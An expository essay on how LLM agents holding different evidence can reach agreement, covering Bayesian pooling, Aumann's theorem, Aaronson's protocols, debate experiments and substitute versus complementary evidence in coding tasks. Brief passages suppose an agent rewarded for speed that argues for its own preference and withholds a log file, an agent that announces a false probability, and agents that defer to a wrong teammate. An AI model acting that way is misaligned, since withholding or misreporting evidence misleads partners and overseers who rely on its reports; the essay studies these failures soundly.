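# Whether AI agents with different evidence can settle a disagreement by argument

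## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that can read files, run commands and call other software as it works towards a goal over many steps. Developers often put two or more agents on one task, and when the agents disagree, a common remedy is to let them argue until they settle on an answer. They sometimes settle on the answer that their combined knowledge supports and sometimes on one that it doesn't, but the agreement looks the same from outside. Researchers have studied the difference through probability theory, the social psychology of committees and, more recently, experiments on LLMs.

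### Two agents and a rounding rule

In this constructed example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, agents A and B are writing a billing function that rounds amounts to whole cents, and they must decide how to round exact halves. The "half up" rule rounds 2.5 to 3, while "half to even" rounds a half to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. Both rules round 3.5 to 4, so they give the same result in many cases. Before reading anything, both agents think the two rules are equally likely to be correct, so their prior odds are one to one. Because they start from the same probabilities, they have a *common prior*.

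A then reads a specification whose wording is three times as likely if the correct rule is half up as if it is half to even. This isn't conclusive, since the specification may be out of date. B reads production logs whose entries are twelve times as likely under half to even as under half up. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by these ratios, which gives A odds of 3 to 1 for half up, or 75%, and B odds of 12 to 1 for half to even, or about 92%. These are their *posteriors*, the probabilities they hold after accounting for their evidence. Neither agent has made a mistake, but they want to write different code.

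A competent reader who has seen both documents would put the odds for half to even at 12 divided by 3, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. This is the *pooled answer*, the one the argument ought to reach. It is weaker than B's own view because the specification is evidence against that view. It can also be wrong, since the correct rule is half up in one such case out of five.

Deferring and averaging both give the wrong probability. If A defers to B, the pair picks the better-supported rule but holds it at 92%, which is too confident. If B defers to A, they pick the wrong rule. Averaging does a bit better. A gives the half-to-even rule 25% and B gives it 92%, so the average is 59%. With two agents and an even prior, the average always falls on the right side of 50%, but it gets the strength of the conclusion wrong. That matters if a team would ship at 80% but ask a human at 59%. Averaging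 also ignores the added support when agents with separate evidence agree. Two independent 80% opinions pool to odds of 16 to 1, or 94%, while their average stays at 80%. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) argue that averaging has a "procedural" justification but not an "epistemic" one. Roughly, it may treat two opinions fairly, but it doesn't establish what the evidence supports.

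The multiplication has conditions of its own. One is that nothing gets counted twice. Suppose both agents had also read a code comment favouring half to even by 2 to 1. This is *shared evidence*, information all the agents have seen, as opposed to the *private evidence* that only one of them has. A's odds for half to even are now 2 to 3 and B's are 24 to 1. Multiplying gives 16 to 1, but the comment is in there twice. The rule for two agents is

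pooled odds = (A's odds × B's odds) ÷ odds from the shared evidence alone,

where those last odds include the prior. That gives 8 to 1, or 89% instead of 94%. The correction is worth having in practice. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave three agents one sensor reading each, right 70% of the time, plus a shared inspection report. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B or Qwen3.5-27B, two small open models, and the score was log loss, which penalises putting a low probability on what turns out to be true. The corrected rule scored 0.440, the best score possible given all the readings. Averaging scored 0.514. Multiplying without the correction scored 0.560, worse than averaging.

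The other condition is harder to check. The two pieces of evidence must be independent given the correct rule, which means that once you know which rule is right, reading the specification should not help you predict the logs. Suppose the specification applies from version 4 of the software and the logs come from version 3. Neither agent alone would change its number, but the two version numbers together remove most of the logs' weight as evidence, and half up may well become the more probable rule. Chu and Shen give a starker case, in which one agent knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered and the other knows which one arrived. Each correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents can settle the question by sharing what they know, but not by combining those two numbers.

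All of this also assumes that the agents are *calibrated*, so that, for example, about 70% of the claims an agent gives 70% are true. If B tends to say 92% when 75% would be accurate, the correct pooled probability is 50%, not 80%.

### Where disagreements come from

A and B disagree because they have read different things, but agents can also disagree after reading the same thing. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) asked copies of one ChatGPT-based model how many gems were in a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answered 225 and another answered 595, which is correct. Both had the same facts, but the first had made an algebra mistake, and the way to resolve the disagreement was to check the working.

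Agents can also have different goals. An agent rewarded for finishing quickly has a reason to argue for whichever rounding rule requires no change to its code, and to keep quiet about a log file that would mean rewriting it. More discussion may not help, because the agent chooses what to share.

In principle, we can tell these apart by showing every agent all the files. If the disagreement disappears, it came from different evidence, and if it remains, it came from reasoning or goals. The distinction affects how the agents should use each other's opinions. If A and B had both read both documents and still arrived at 75% for half up and 92% for half to even, at least one of them would have misjudged something, and multiplying their odds would count the same two documents twice. Dietrich and List likewise make the choice of pooling rule depend on whether people's probabilities rest on shared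 or private information. The distinction also limits what much of the experimental literature can show. In the usual debate study, as Chu and Shen point out, every agent sees the same question and evidence, so the agents can reweigh or revise answers but have no new facts to give each other.

Outside such studies, agents often have different evidence. A large code repository doesn't fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Coding agents therefore end up inspecting different files, as Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, much as robots carry different sensors. Agents also have different tools and permissions, so one can query the production logs while another can only read documentation. In programming, the evidence is often divided deliberately, with each agent writing its own part.

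Shi and colleagues argue that the limits on bandwidth, memory and context that led someone to split the work among agents also make it hard for the agents to send each other everything. Even an agent that receives everything may have trouble using it. Chu and Shen sent a reader running on Qwen3.5-27B an entire 1,024-row table in a compressed code and asked for one entry. The reader got 22 of 25 cases right when allowed 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, and all 25 when allowed 32,768.

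### Two things called debate

The word "debate" covers two arrangements in this literature. In *cooperative debate*, the agents themselves must reach a joint answer. Du and colleagues introduced a widely imitated version in 2023, in which several copies of a model answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. Three copies debating for two rounds answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0% for a single copy. They also noticed that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

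In *judged debate*, the agents argue for opposing answers and a third party decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the paper's example, the agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The game is zero-sum, so each agent maximises its own chance of winning. If Alice then says that Hawaii would be even better, she loses, because switching concedes that Alaska was not the best answer.

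That switch could be the most useful move in a cooperative debate, so success in one arrangement is weak evidence about the other. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, with a judge there to notice the refutation. A and B have no separate judge. Each must both argue and evaluate the arguments, so if one is too easily persuaded, nobody else is there to catch the error.

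### Scoring an exchange

To score a cooperative debate, take one agent's answer before it hears its partner and again afterwards. There are four possibilities.

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Right answer kept | *Capitulation* |
| **Wrong before** | *Correction* | Still wrong |

The bottom right cell can include changes from one wrong answer to another. In the treasure-chest problem, the copy that began with 225 went to 560 before it reached 595. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) likewise finds that when agents adopt a peer's answer, some of the changes are corrections, some are new errors and some replace one wrong answer with another. A and B can't make that last kind of change because they have only two rounding rules to choose from, but agents writing free-form code can.

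Overall accuracy can hide how many answers a discussion changes. Suppose an agent starts out right on 70 of 100 tasks. Talking to a partner corrects half of its 30 errors, a gain of 15, and overturns a fifth of its 70 right answers, a loss of 14. Accuracy rises only from 70% to 71%, so the discussion appears to have had little effect, although it changed 29 answers. A more accurate agent has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. If an agent starts at 90%, correcting half its errors gains 5 tasks, and overturning about one in eighteen of its right answers cancels that gain. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B frequently switched from right answers to wrong ones after reading their peers' reasoning. Those models are small and well behind current ones, and all the agents saw the same questions.

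The table records what happened to an answer but not why. *Deference* means adopting a partner's answer because the partner gave it, without weighing the evidence. It produces a correction when the partner is right and a capitulation when the partner is wrong. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) includes reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 that show deference. In one, a model that answers correctly when alone reads a teammate's wrong answer and writes that it will "follow the teammate's conclusion for consistency".

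If we read the table as a record of the *partner's* answers, we can define two kinds of agent. A *corrector* changes its partner's wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone. A *yes-man* approves whatever its partner proposes. The two behave differently only when the partner is wrong. If the partner is right nine times in ten, the yes-man's approvals are also right nine times in ten, and it will look like a decent reviewer. Counting corrections alone isn't enough to identify a corrector, because an agent that objected to everything might fix many errors while overturning many right answers.

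We want to know whether an agent's readiness to concede depends on who is right. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Kaafar and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to this in seven LLMs from four vendors. It separates how readily a model concedes in general from how much more readily it concedes to a genuine correction than to manipulation. The pressure comes from users, so the study bears only indirectly on how agents respond to partner agents.

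### The comparisons an experiment needs

An experiment on agents with private evidence needs three scores: each agent alone, the agents after talking, and one agent given all the evidence. Researchers need the solo scores to tell whether talking helped, and the fully informed agent's score to tell whether a poor result reflects a bad exchange or a task that was too hard for the model anyway.

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on 65 *hidden profile* tasks. In these tasks, the shared evidence favours a wrong option, and only the combined private evidence reveals the right one. Before discussion, agents were right 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model. Average accuracy across models was 30.1% after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single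 agents given all the facts. Discussion therefore improved accuracy but closed less than half of the gap to single agents with full information.

The scores for individual models show why the fully informed agent is needed. On the same tasks, *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tiny Qwen3-0.6B scored 18.5% after ordinary round-robin discussion and only 35.9% when given all the evidence, so much of its failure came from its own reasoning. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 7.7% before discussion, 43.1% after it and 95.4% with all the evidence. Because it could solve nearly every task when fully informed, its failures after discussion came mainly from the exchange.

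When all the agents have the same evidence, a majority vote on their solo answers, with no discussion, is a tougher baseline. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B on seven benchmarks, and the vote averaged 76.9% against 73.8% for the best form of debate. A vote is much less useful when the evidence is private, because A and B would tie, and in a hidden profile most voters start out wrong.

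The fully informed agent is a useful reference point, but a group can outperform it. Babu and colleagues used software to choose which agent should speak next and what to ask it for. Their groups with divided evidence matched or beat the fully informed agent on 11 of 12 models, presumably because a model given every fact at once can still overlook some. A firmer benchmark exists only where someone can calculate the answer from the pooled evidence exactly, as Chu and Shen do for their sensors. For A and B, that answer is 80%.

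## What agreement theorems guarantee, and why agreement can be wrong

A and B can get to 80% without showing each other any documents. Each announces its probability, and the other works out what evidence would have led to that number. This builds on "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976), in which the economist Robert Aumann proved that two Bayesian agents with a common prior can't hold different probabilities for a claim once those probabilities are common knowledge between them. Others later worked out how agents get to that point by talking, and how long it takes. But the probability they agree on is sometimes far from the one they would reach by pooling their evidence.

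### The theorem and its proof

Aumann's model starts from a set of possible states of the world. An agent's evidence divides this set into cells. The agent knows which cell the true state lies in but can't tell apart the states within it. The whole division is the agent's *partition*. In the rounding example, suppose that the specification can favour either rule by 3 to 1 and the logs can favour either rule by 12 to 1. Those ratios fit 104 equally likely cases, which divide up like this:

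| | Logs favour half to even | Logs favour half up |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification favours half up** | half to even correct in 12, half up in 3 | half to even correct in 1, half up in 36 |
| **Specification favours half to even** | half to even correct in 36, half up in 1 | half to even correct in 3, half up in 12 |

A has read the specification, so it knows the case is in the top row, where half to even is correct in 13 of 52 cases. A therefore gives half to even a probability of 25%. B has read the logs, so it knows the case is in the left column, where half to even is correct in 48 of 52 cases, and it gives a probability of 92%. Anyone who knew both the row and the column would give 80%, because half to even is correct in 12 of the 15 cases in the top left box.

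A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, trace this wording to the philosopher David Lewis. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, give an equivalent definition that doesn't require checking an endless list. It uses *self-evident* events. An event is a set of states, and it is self-evident if, whenever the true state is in the set, every agent knows that it is. Such a set must consist of whole cells of A's partition and also of whole cells of B's. A fact is common knowledge if the true state is in some self-evident set and the fact holds in every state of that set.

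In the table, A's cells are the rows and B's are the columns, so only the entire table consists of both whole rows and whole columns. A's 25% is therefore not common knowledge before the agents talk. B can't rule out the bottom row, where A's probability would be 75%, so their disagreement is compatible with the theorem.

Suppose it is common knowledge that A's probability for some claim is a and B's is b. The proof that a equals b has five steps.

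1. By the definition, there is a self-evident set of states, Z, throughout which A's probability is a and B's is b.
2. Z consists of whole cells of A's partition. In each of them the claim holds in a share a of the cases, because that is what it means for A's probability to be a.
3. Joining cells that all have the same share leaves the share unchanged. So the claim holds in a share a of Z.
4. Z also consists of whole cells of B's partition, and by the same reasoning the claim holds in a share b of Z.
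5. A single set has a single share, so a = b.

The last step depends on the common prior. If the agents had started with different probabilities for the states in Z, they could compute different shares. Steps 2 and 4 assume Bayesian updating, because they treat each agent's probability as the share of its cell in which the claim holds. The proof doesn't require either agent to know what the other has read.

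### Reaching agreement by talking

The theorem describes the end of a conversation but not how the agents get there. In 1982, the economists Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis gave a procedure for reaching agreement, which the computer scientist Aaronson calls the "standard protocol" in *The Complexity of Agreement*. The agents take turns announcing their current probabilities, and each updates on what it hears. An announcement can rule out states that were still possible, but with finitely many states, this must eventually stop. At that point each agent could have predicted the other's announcement from what was already public, so both probabilities are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

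In the rounding example, the agents reach the pooled answer of 80% after two announcements, without either quoting from its document. A announces 25%. B reasons that A would have announced 75% if the specification had favoured half to even, so B strikes out the bottom row. That leaves B with the top left box, so B moves from 92% to 80% and announces the new figure. A then reasons that B would have announced 1 in 37, or about 3%, if the logs had favoured half up. A therefore strikes out the right-hand column and moves from 25% to 80%.

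A moved by 55 points and B by only 12 because B's evidence was stronger, not because A deferred to B. B's final figure also reflects A's evidence.

Before B replies, A thinks there is a 15 in 52 chance that B will say 80% and a 37 in 52 chance that B will say 3%. The average of those replies, weighted by their chances, is exactly 25%, the number A has just announced. In general, an agent that has just announced its probability should expect its partner's next probability to equal it, on average, a result Aaronson credits to the economist Robin Hanson. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob to move to about 90% after hearing her number, perhaps to 85% or 95%. Most people would expect him to move only to 10% or 15%. If one party can foresee that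 the other will move only slightly, at least one of them isn't reasoning as the theorem assumes.

### How long the conversation takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that the conversation ends, and Aaronson showed in 2005 that it need not be extremely long if approximate agreement is enough. Aaronson had suspected that it would be, and that this explained why honest, rational people still disagree. Approximate agreement means that the two probabilities end up within ε of each other, except with some small chance δ. The standard protocol achieves this in at most 1/(δε²) messages. Agreeing within 10 percentage points with 90% probability therefore takes at most 1,000 messages, and halving the tolerance to 5 points raises the limit to 4,000. The limit is the same however much the agents have read.

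The proof uses the square of an agent's probability, averaged over all possible states. This quantity lies between 0 and 1, and for a given claim it is higher when the agent's evidence better separates the cases where the claim is true from those where it is false. After hearing A's announcement, B has the information in A's number as well as B's own evidence. Aaronson shows that B's average square then exceeds A's by exactly the average squared gap between their probabilities. In the rounding example, A's average square is 0.31, and B's after hearing A is 0.44. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message therefore raises the quantity by more than δε². Since the quantity can't exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

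A probability can have endlessly many decimal places, so counting messages could understate how much the agents communicate. Aaronson avoided this by limiting each message to two bits. His method uses an imaginary observer, Charlie, who has the same prior as the agents and hears every message but has seen none of the evidence. Both agents can compute Charlie's current probability. On its turn, an agent sends "high" if its own probability is above Charlie's by more than ε/4, "low" if it is below by more than ε/4, and "medium" otherwise.

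With a tolerance of 20 points, the threshold is 5 points. In the rounding example, Charlie starts at 50%. A, at 25%, sends "low", from which Charlie learns that the correct box is in the top row and drops to 25%. B, by now at 80%, sends "high". That leaves only the top left box, and all three are at 80% after four bits.

The upper bound on messages for the two-bit version is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but the constant in Aaronson's proof, which he didn't try to make small, is 3,072. That would allow about three million messages for the 10-point case. The bound therefore shows how the number of messages grows as δ and ε shrink, but it isn't useful for estimating how many messages agents will need. It may also be far too high, since the best lower bound in the paper that holds for every protocol grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Aaronson also constructed cases in which announcing probabilities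 takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a protocol that deliberately adds noise to the messages needs two.

The number of bits the agents must exchange to agree doesn't depend on how much they know. In contrast, two parties who hold n bits each must exchange on the order of n bits to compute a random function of all of them, even approximately. Agreement takes less communication because the agents can stop at any value where their probabilities match. Aaronson says explicitly that the analysis ignores whether this shared probability fits the outside world.

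Agents also need time to compute their messages. Aaronson showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate the conversation convincingly, in a time that again doesn't depend on how much they know. But that time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and with a tolerance of ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ alone contributes a factor of a million to the exponent.

### Testing the premises

Two agents exchanging messages may never have common knowledge in the strict sense, where each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. A message can arrive truncated, or the recipient can skim it, so the sender can't be certain that the recipient knows what it said. But nearly common knowledge is enough to make the agents' probabilities nearly equal. Pacuit and Yang describe an early version of this result by Monderer and Samet, which Neeman later tightened. The result replaces "knows" with "believes with probability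 at least p" at every level, and the agents' probabilities can then differ by at most 1 − p. If p is 95%, that is 5 percentage points.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues use a different measure, which also covers continuous quantities and noisy channels. It allows two kinds of error. The agents may recognise the relevant set of states only up to a small error, and the facts about their probabilities may fail in a small part of that set. The gap between the probabilities is then at most twice the sum of the two errors, so small failures of this premise allow only small disagreements. If each error is 2%, the agents' probabilities can differ by at most 8 percentage points.

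The assumption of a common prior is much stronger than it looks. Aaronson notes that it rules out several everyday explanations of disagreement, because a common prior would include the same probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing a piece of evidence. Aaronson defends the assumption by asking what made two people's priors differ. Whatever the influence was, it can be counted as evidence if the priors are taken from before it. If the differences are traced all the way back to genes, it is hard to say why you should trust a prior that other genes would have replaced. The defence is therefore partly about what a rational agent ought to do, and it doesn't show that any two agents actually share a prior.

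Whether two AI agents share a common prior probably depends on the pair. Two copies of one model that start from the same prompt are about as close as one could hope for. Models from different developers, or copies with different instructions, may not be close at all. Even a common prior can be wrong, and Aaronson concedes that little can be proved when the agents' priors match each other but not reality.

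*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) works out how much communication agents need to reach agreement when their priors differ. The agents exchange messages until what remains of their beliefs could have come from a single prior, then adopt that prior and continue much as in Aaronson's protocol. An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), puts the number of messages for two agents and one task at the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the world. Aaronson's bound had no D term. If a disagreement about some code depends on 30 yes-or-no facts, D is 2³⁰, about a billion. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi said that D is usually exponentially large in practice.

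A matching lower bound holds only for some protocols. If the priors are at least a distance ν apart, and no single bit changes the odds by more than a fixed factor, then agents who first build a common prior in a certain standard way need on the order of Dν + log(1/ε) bits in the worst case. Nayebi's lower bound for all protocols does not depend on D, so a better procedure might avoid most of this communication, but I know of no reason to expect that agents would happen to find it by arguing.

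No language model carries out exact Bayesian updating over all the states of a code repository. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bayesian agents with calibrated ones and drops the common prior. In its setting, two parties hold a long series of conversations, each about a new case, and learn the true answer after each one. The agents must satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, across all the occasions when the partner has just said 40% and the agent replies 70%, the claim must be true 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers at every round. Whether language models meet this condition is an empirical question.

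The condition leads to agreement because each reply that differs from the last prediction reduces the error. On the occasions just described, the partner's 40% has a mean squared error 0.09 higher than the agent's 70%, the square of the gap between them. So every reply that still differs by more than ε cuts the mean squared error by more than ε². The error can't fall below zero, so all but a fraction δ of the conversations must end in agreement within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same bound as Aaronson's. The final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first one, and the gain is larger in longer conversations. If the parties instead exchange only the action each recommends, such as shipping the code or asking a human, the bound falls to 1/(εδ), where ε now measures how much worse one action is than the other. With ε and δ both set at 10%, the bound is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

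Collina and colleagues also give an efficient method for turning any predictive model into one that meets the condition. The method relies on feedback, so two coding agents that never find out whether their function was right can't use it. The guarantee also applies only to most conversations in a long run, so any particular conversation may fall outside it.

Aumann's theorem concerns the probabilities that agents actually hold, so honesty matters only once they have to announce them. None of the results above corrects for a dishonest announcement. Suppose A's specification had favoured rounding half to even, but A wanted half up and falsely announced 25%. B would strike out the wrong row and settle on 80%, when the true figure is 36 out of 37, or about 97%.

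Research on markets offers a partial reply, since traders reveal their information by buying and selling and may profit from waiting. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, describe a result by Chen and Waggoner. Roughly, traders reveal everything at the first chance when each trader's information loses value as others reveal theirs, because waiting would reduce their profit. If information gains value as others reveal theirs, traders profit by holding back. Agents rewarded only for the joint answer don't have this motive to hold back.

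### Agreeing at once on a useless answer

Now suppose that every premise holds. A and B are writing a function that takes an amount from a calling program and stores it in a database. A has read the caller's code and knows whether it sends dollars or cents. B has read the database schema and knows whether it stores dollars or cents. Each side is equally likely to use either unit, independently of the other. The function has to convert the amount only if the units differ.

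A finds that the caller sends cents. The database is as likely to store dollars as cents, so A gives a 50% probability that the function must convert. B also gives 50%, whatever it has found in the schema. They announce these numbers and agree. Further rounds won't help, because A would also have announced 50% if the caller sent dollars, so B learns nothing from the number. But if A wrote "the caller sends cents", B could combine that with the schema and know for certain whether the function must convert.

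Frongillo and colleagues use a simple version of this case, with the same structure as the connector example from the previous section. Each agent holds a random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Both agents are Bayesian, honest and calibrated, and their probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann's theorem and the bounds of Aaronson and of Collina and colleagues all hold, and the agents agree after the minimum number of messages.

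The same failure can happen without an exact tie if the agents stop early or round their numbers. Suppose each side uses cents with probability 51%. An A that has seen cents announces 49%, and an A that has seen dollars announces 51%. An ideal B can tell from the number which one A has seen, and it then knows the answer for certain. But the agents' first numbers were at most 2 points apart, so any rule that ends the discussion when they are "close enough" would have ended it before B replied. If A had rounded to "about half", or sent "medium" in Aaronson's protocol, B couldn't have told what A had seen. Aaronson warns of cases like this, in which agents nearly agree for many steps and then "disagree violently" at the next.

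### Substitutes and complements

The two examples differ in how the pieces of evidence combine. One can measure the value of a piece of evidence by how much it lowers the expected squared error of a prediction. In the rounding example, the specification alone lowers the error by about 0.06, from 0.25 to about 0.19. For someone who already knows the logs, it lowers the error by only 0.006, from 0.071 to 0.065. The specification and the logs are *substitutes*, because each is worth less once the other is known. In the units example, the caller's unit and the database's unit are *complements*, because knowing the caller's unit doesn't lower the error on its own but removes the whole error of 0.25 once the database's unit is known.

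Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition of this kind under which agents who agree must also be right, meaning close to the pooled answer. The condition has to hold throughout a conversation, not only at its start. As the agents talk, they rule out rows and columns of the table of possible evidence. What remains is always a smaller table that combines some set S of A's possible findings with some set T of B's. Frongillo and colleagues call this smaller table a rectangle. Their condition, *rectangle substitutes*, is that in every rectangle, A's exact finding is worth no more to someone who knows B's exact finding than to someone who knows only the rectangle.

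In symbols, let Y be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, let σ be A's finding and τ be B's, and write μ for the probability of the claim given whatever appears in the brackets after it. Then for every S and T,

E[(Y − μ(S, τ))²] − E[(Y − μ(σ, τ))²] ≤ E[(Y − μ(S, T))²] − E[(Y − μ(σ, T))²],

where E is the average over the cases in that rectangle. The left side is the value of A's finding to someone who knows B's, and the right side is its value to someone who doesn't. For the two units, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0. The rounding table passes the test in every rectangle.

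Under this condition, Frongillo and colleagues proved that agreement implies accuracy, whatever protocol produced the agreement. If a quarter of the mean squared gap between the agents is at most ε, then each agent's mean squared distance from the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3). If the evidence slightly violates the condition, the guarantee weakens by the size of the violation. The agents will also stay close to agreement if they keep talking, so the large late disagreements can't occur.

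The cube root makes the guarantee weak in practice. To be sure of a typical error of at most 10 points, the agents would have to agree to within less than a hundredth of a point. But the same paper shows that one exchange of rough numbers can be enough for evidence of this kind (substitutes). If each agent announces its first probability, rounded to the nearest 10 points, and both update properly on what they hear, their typical distance from the pooled answer is at most 10 points.

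Squared distance is a poor measure of disagreement about rare disasters. If one agent puts the chance that a database migration destroys data at 1% and another puts it at one in ten billion, the squared gap is tiny, although the agents would want very different precautions. Frongillo and colleagues extend both the agreement and the accuracy results to other measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which that gap is large.

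### A counterexample with a shared clue

Frongillo and colleagues show that checking the condition only for the whole table, and not for the smaller rectangles, isn't enough. In their counterexample, both agents see the result of a coin flip, and each also sees a private bit. The two bits match 90% of the time if the coin lands heads and 10% of the time if it lands tails. The question is again whether the bits differ.

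After heads, both agents give 10%, and after tails, both give 90%. They agree from the start, but pooling their evidence would always give 0 or 1. Over the whole table, their evidence counts as substitutes, because either agent's evidence alone lowers the expected error by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09, while adding the other's lowers it by only the remaining 0.09. But the first reduction comes from the coin, which both agents have seen. Within the rectangle where the coin landed heads, one private bit doesn't lower the expected error by itself but lowers it by 0.09 once the other is known, so there the bits are complements.

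The units example turns into this one if both agents have also read a README file stating that all services use the same unit, and such files are right nine times in ten. Both agents then give a 10% probability that the function must convert. They agree and are well calibrated, but in one case out of ten they will ship a function that is wrong by a factor of 100, an error that a single sentence from either agent would have prevented. In practice this is worse than the 50% case, because agents stuck at 50% can see that they don't know, while agents at 10% appear to have settled the matter.

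### Which programming evidence is which

The definitions can be carried over to programming, though the classification below comes from reasoning about typical cases and not from measurement.

| Question | A's evidence | B's evidence | Usual relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rounding rule is correct? | The specification | The production logs | Substitutes |
| Which module causes the crash? | An error trace | A user's report of the same crash | Substitutes |
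| Must the function convert the amount? | The unit the caller sends | The unit the database stores | Complements |
| Will a web page show users' text safely and correctly? | Whether the server escapes it | Whether the page template escapes it | Complements |
| Can two functions block each other forever? | The order in which one takes its locks | The order in which the other takes its locks | Complements |

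Escaping means replacing characters such as "<" so that a browser displays them instead of treating them as code. If neither side escapes the text, an attacker can insert a script, and if both do, users see garbled text. The page works only if exactly one side escapes, as in the units example. Similarly, two functions that each need the same two locks can safely take them in either order if both use the same order, but they can deadlock if they use opposite orders.

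Two sources of evidence about the same fact tend to be substitutes, while facts about the two sides of an interface tend to be complements. But whether they are substitutes or complements depends as much on the question as on the evidence. The specification and the logs are substitutes when the question is which rule is correct. Their version numbers are complements when the question is whether the specification and the logs describe the same software.

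A test that runs the caller and the database together shows directly whether the amounts are right, and once it has run, the agents' separate facts about units add little. Without such a test, the usual way of dividing the work works poorly for agents that exchange only verdicts or probabilities. Developers tend to split a program along its interfaces and give each agent one side, so different agents hold facts that need to be combined.

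## What agents should tell each other: verdicts, probabilities or evidence

When A and B disagree about rounding, each can send the other a verdict, a probability or its evidence. Exchanging verdicts leaves them tied, while exchanging probabilities gets them to the pooled answer of 80%. In the units example, exchanging probabilities leaves both agents at 50%. Sending the evidence works in both cases, but it takes more space, the sender has to pick out the part that matters, and the receiver has to understand it.

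Chu and Shen measured in November 2026 how much accuracy agents can lose by sending probabilities instead of evidence. In a fuller version of their connector example, the delivered product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. When the agents sent probabilities and software combined them, correcting for shared evidence, the answer was right in 44 of 60 cases. When software instead forwarded the specifications to a final model, the answer was right in all 60. This held for Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-E4B. The Qwen agents' own probabilities were exactly correct, so the message format caused their 16 errors.

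That seems to favour sharing evidence, but two other studies from 2026 give opposite advice. Shi and colleagues recommend that agents send corrected probabilities. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has agents exchange documents and hide every number.

### Verdicts and probabilities in a chain of clues

Shi and colleagues built a task in which verdicts get stuck and probabilities don't. Two agents must choose between action 1 and action 0. There is a row of bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. A sees the first, third, fifth and so on, and B sees the rest. The probability that action 1 is correct is

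p* = 1/2 + α₁b₁ + α₂b₁b₂ + α₃b₁b₂b₃ + …,

where the b's are the bits and the α's are positive weights that both agents know, adding up to less than 1/2. Every term after the first multiplies bits from both agents, so neither can work out p* alone. The task is a simple model of reasoning in steps, where each new clue makes sense only in light of the conclusion so far.

Take three bits, +1, −1 and +1, with weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. If the agents send probabilities, the conversation goes like this:

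1. A knows that the first bit is +1. The later terms all contain B's bit, which could equally be +1 or −1, so for A they average out to zero. A announces 0.70.
2. B infers that the first bit is +1, because otherwise A would have announced 0.30. B's own bit is −1, which makes the second term −0.15. B announces 0.55.
3. A infers B's bit, because +1 would have produced 0.85. The third term is therefore −0.10, and A announces 0.45.

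The full evidence narrowly favours action 0. Now suppose the agents send only verdicts. A chooses action 1. B gets to 0.55 as before and also chooses action 1. But B would have made the same choice at 0.85, so A learns nothing about B's bit, stays at 0.70 and repeats its verdict in every later round.

Shi and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. For probabilities, they assume that agents report exact values and that different clues always lead to different numbers. The message in round k then equals 1/2 plus the first k terms, so the last message is the pooled answer. Round k also lowers the expected squared error by α_k². In the example, the excess over the pooled answer's error falls from 0.0725 before anyone speaks to 0.0325, then 0.01, then zero. For verdicts, they prove that if α₁ is larger than α₂, every verdict in every round repeats the first bit. With the three weights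 above, that verdict differs from the one the full evidence favours whenever the second bit is −1 and the third is +1, which is one case in four.

The loss is smaller than the one-in-four figure suggests. In those cases the full evidence favours the other action by only 55 to 45, so agents that exchange verdicts choose correctly 70% of the time overall, compared with 72.5% for agents that exchange probabilities. Different weights would change the size of the loss.

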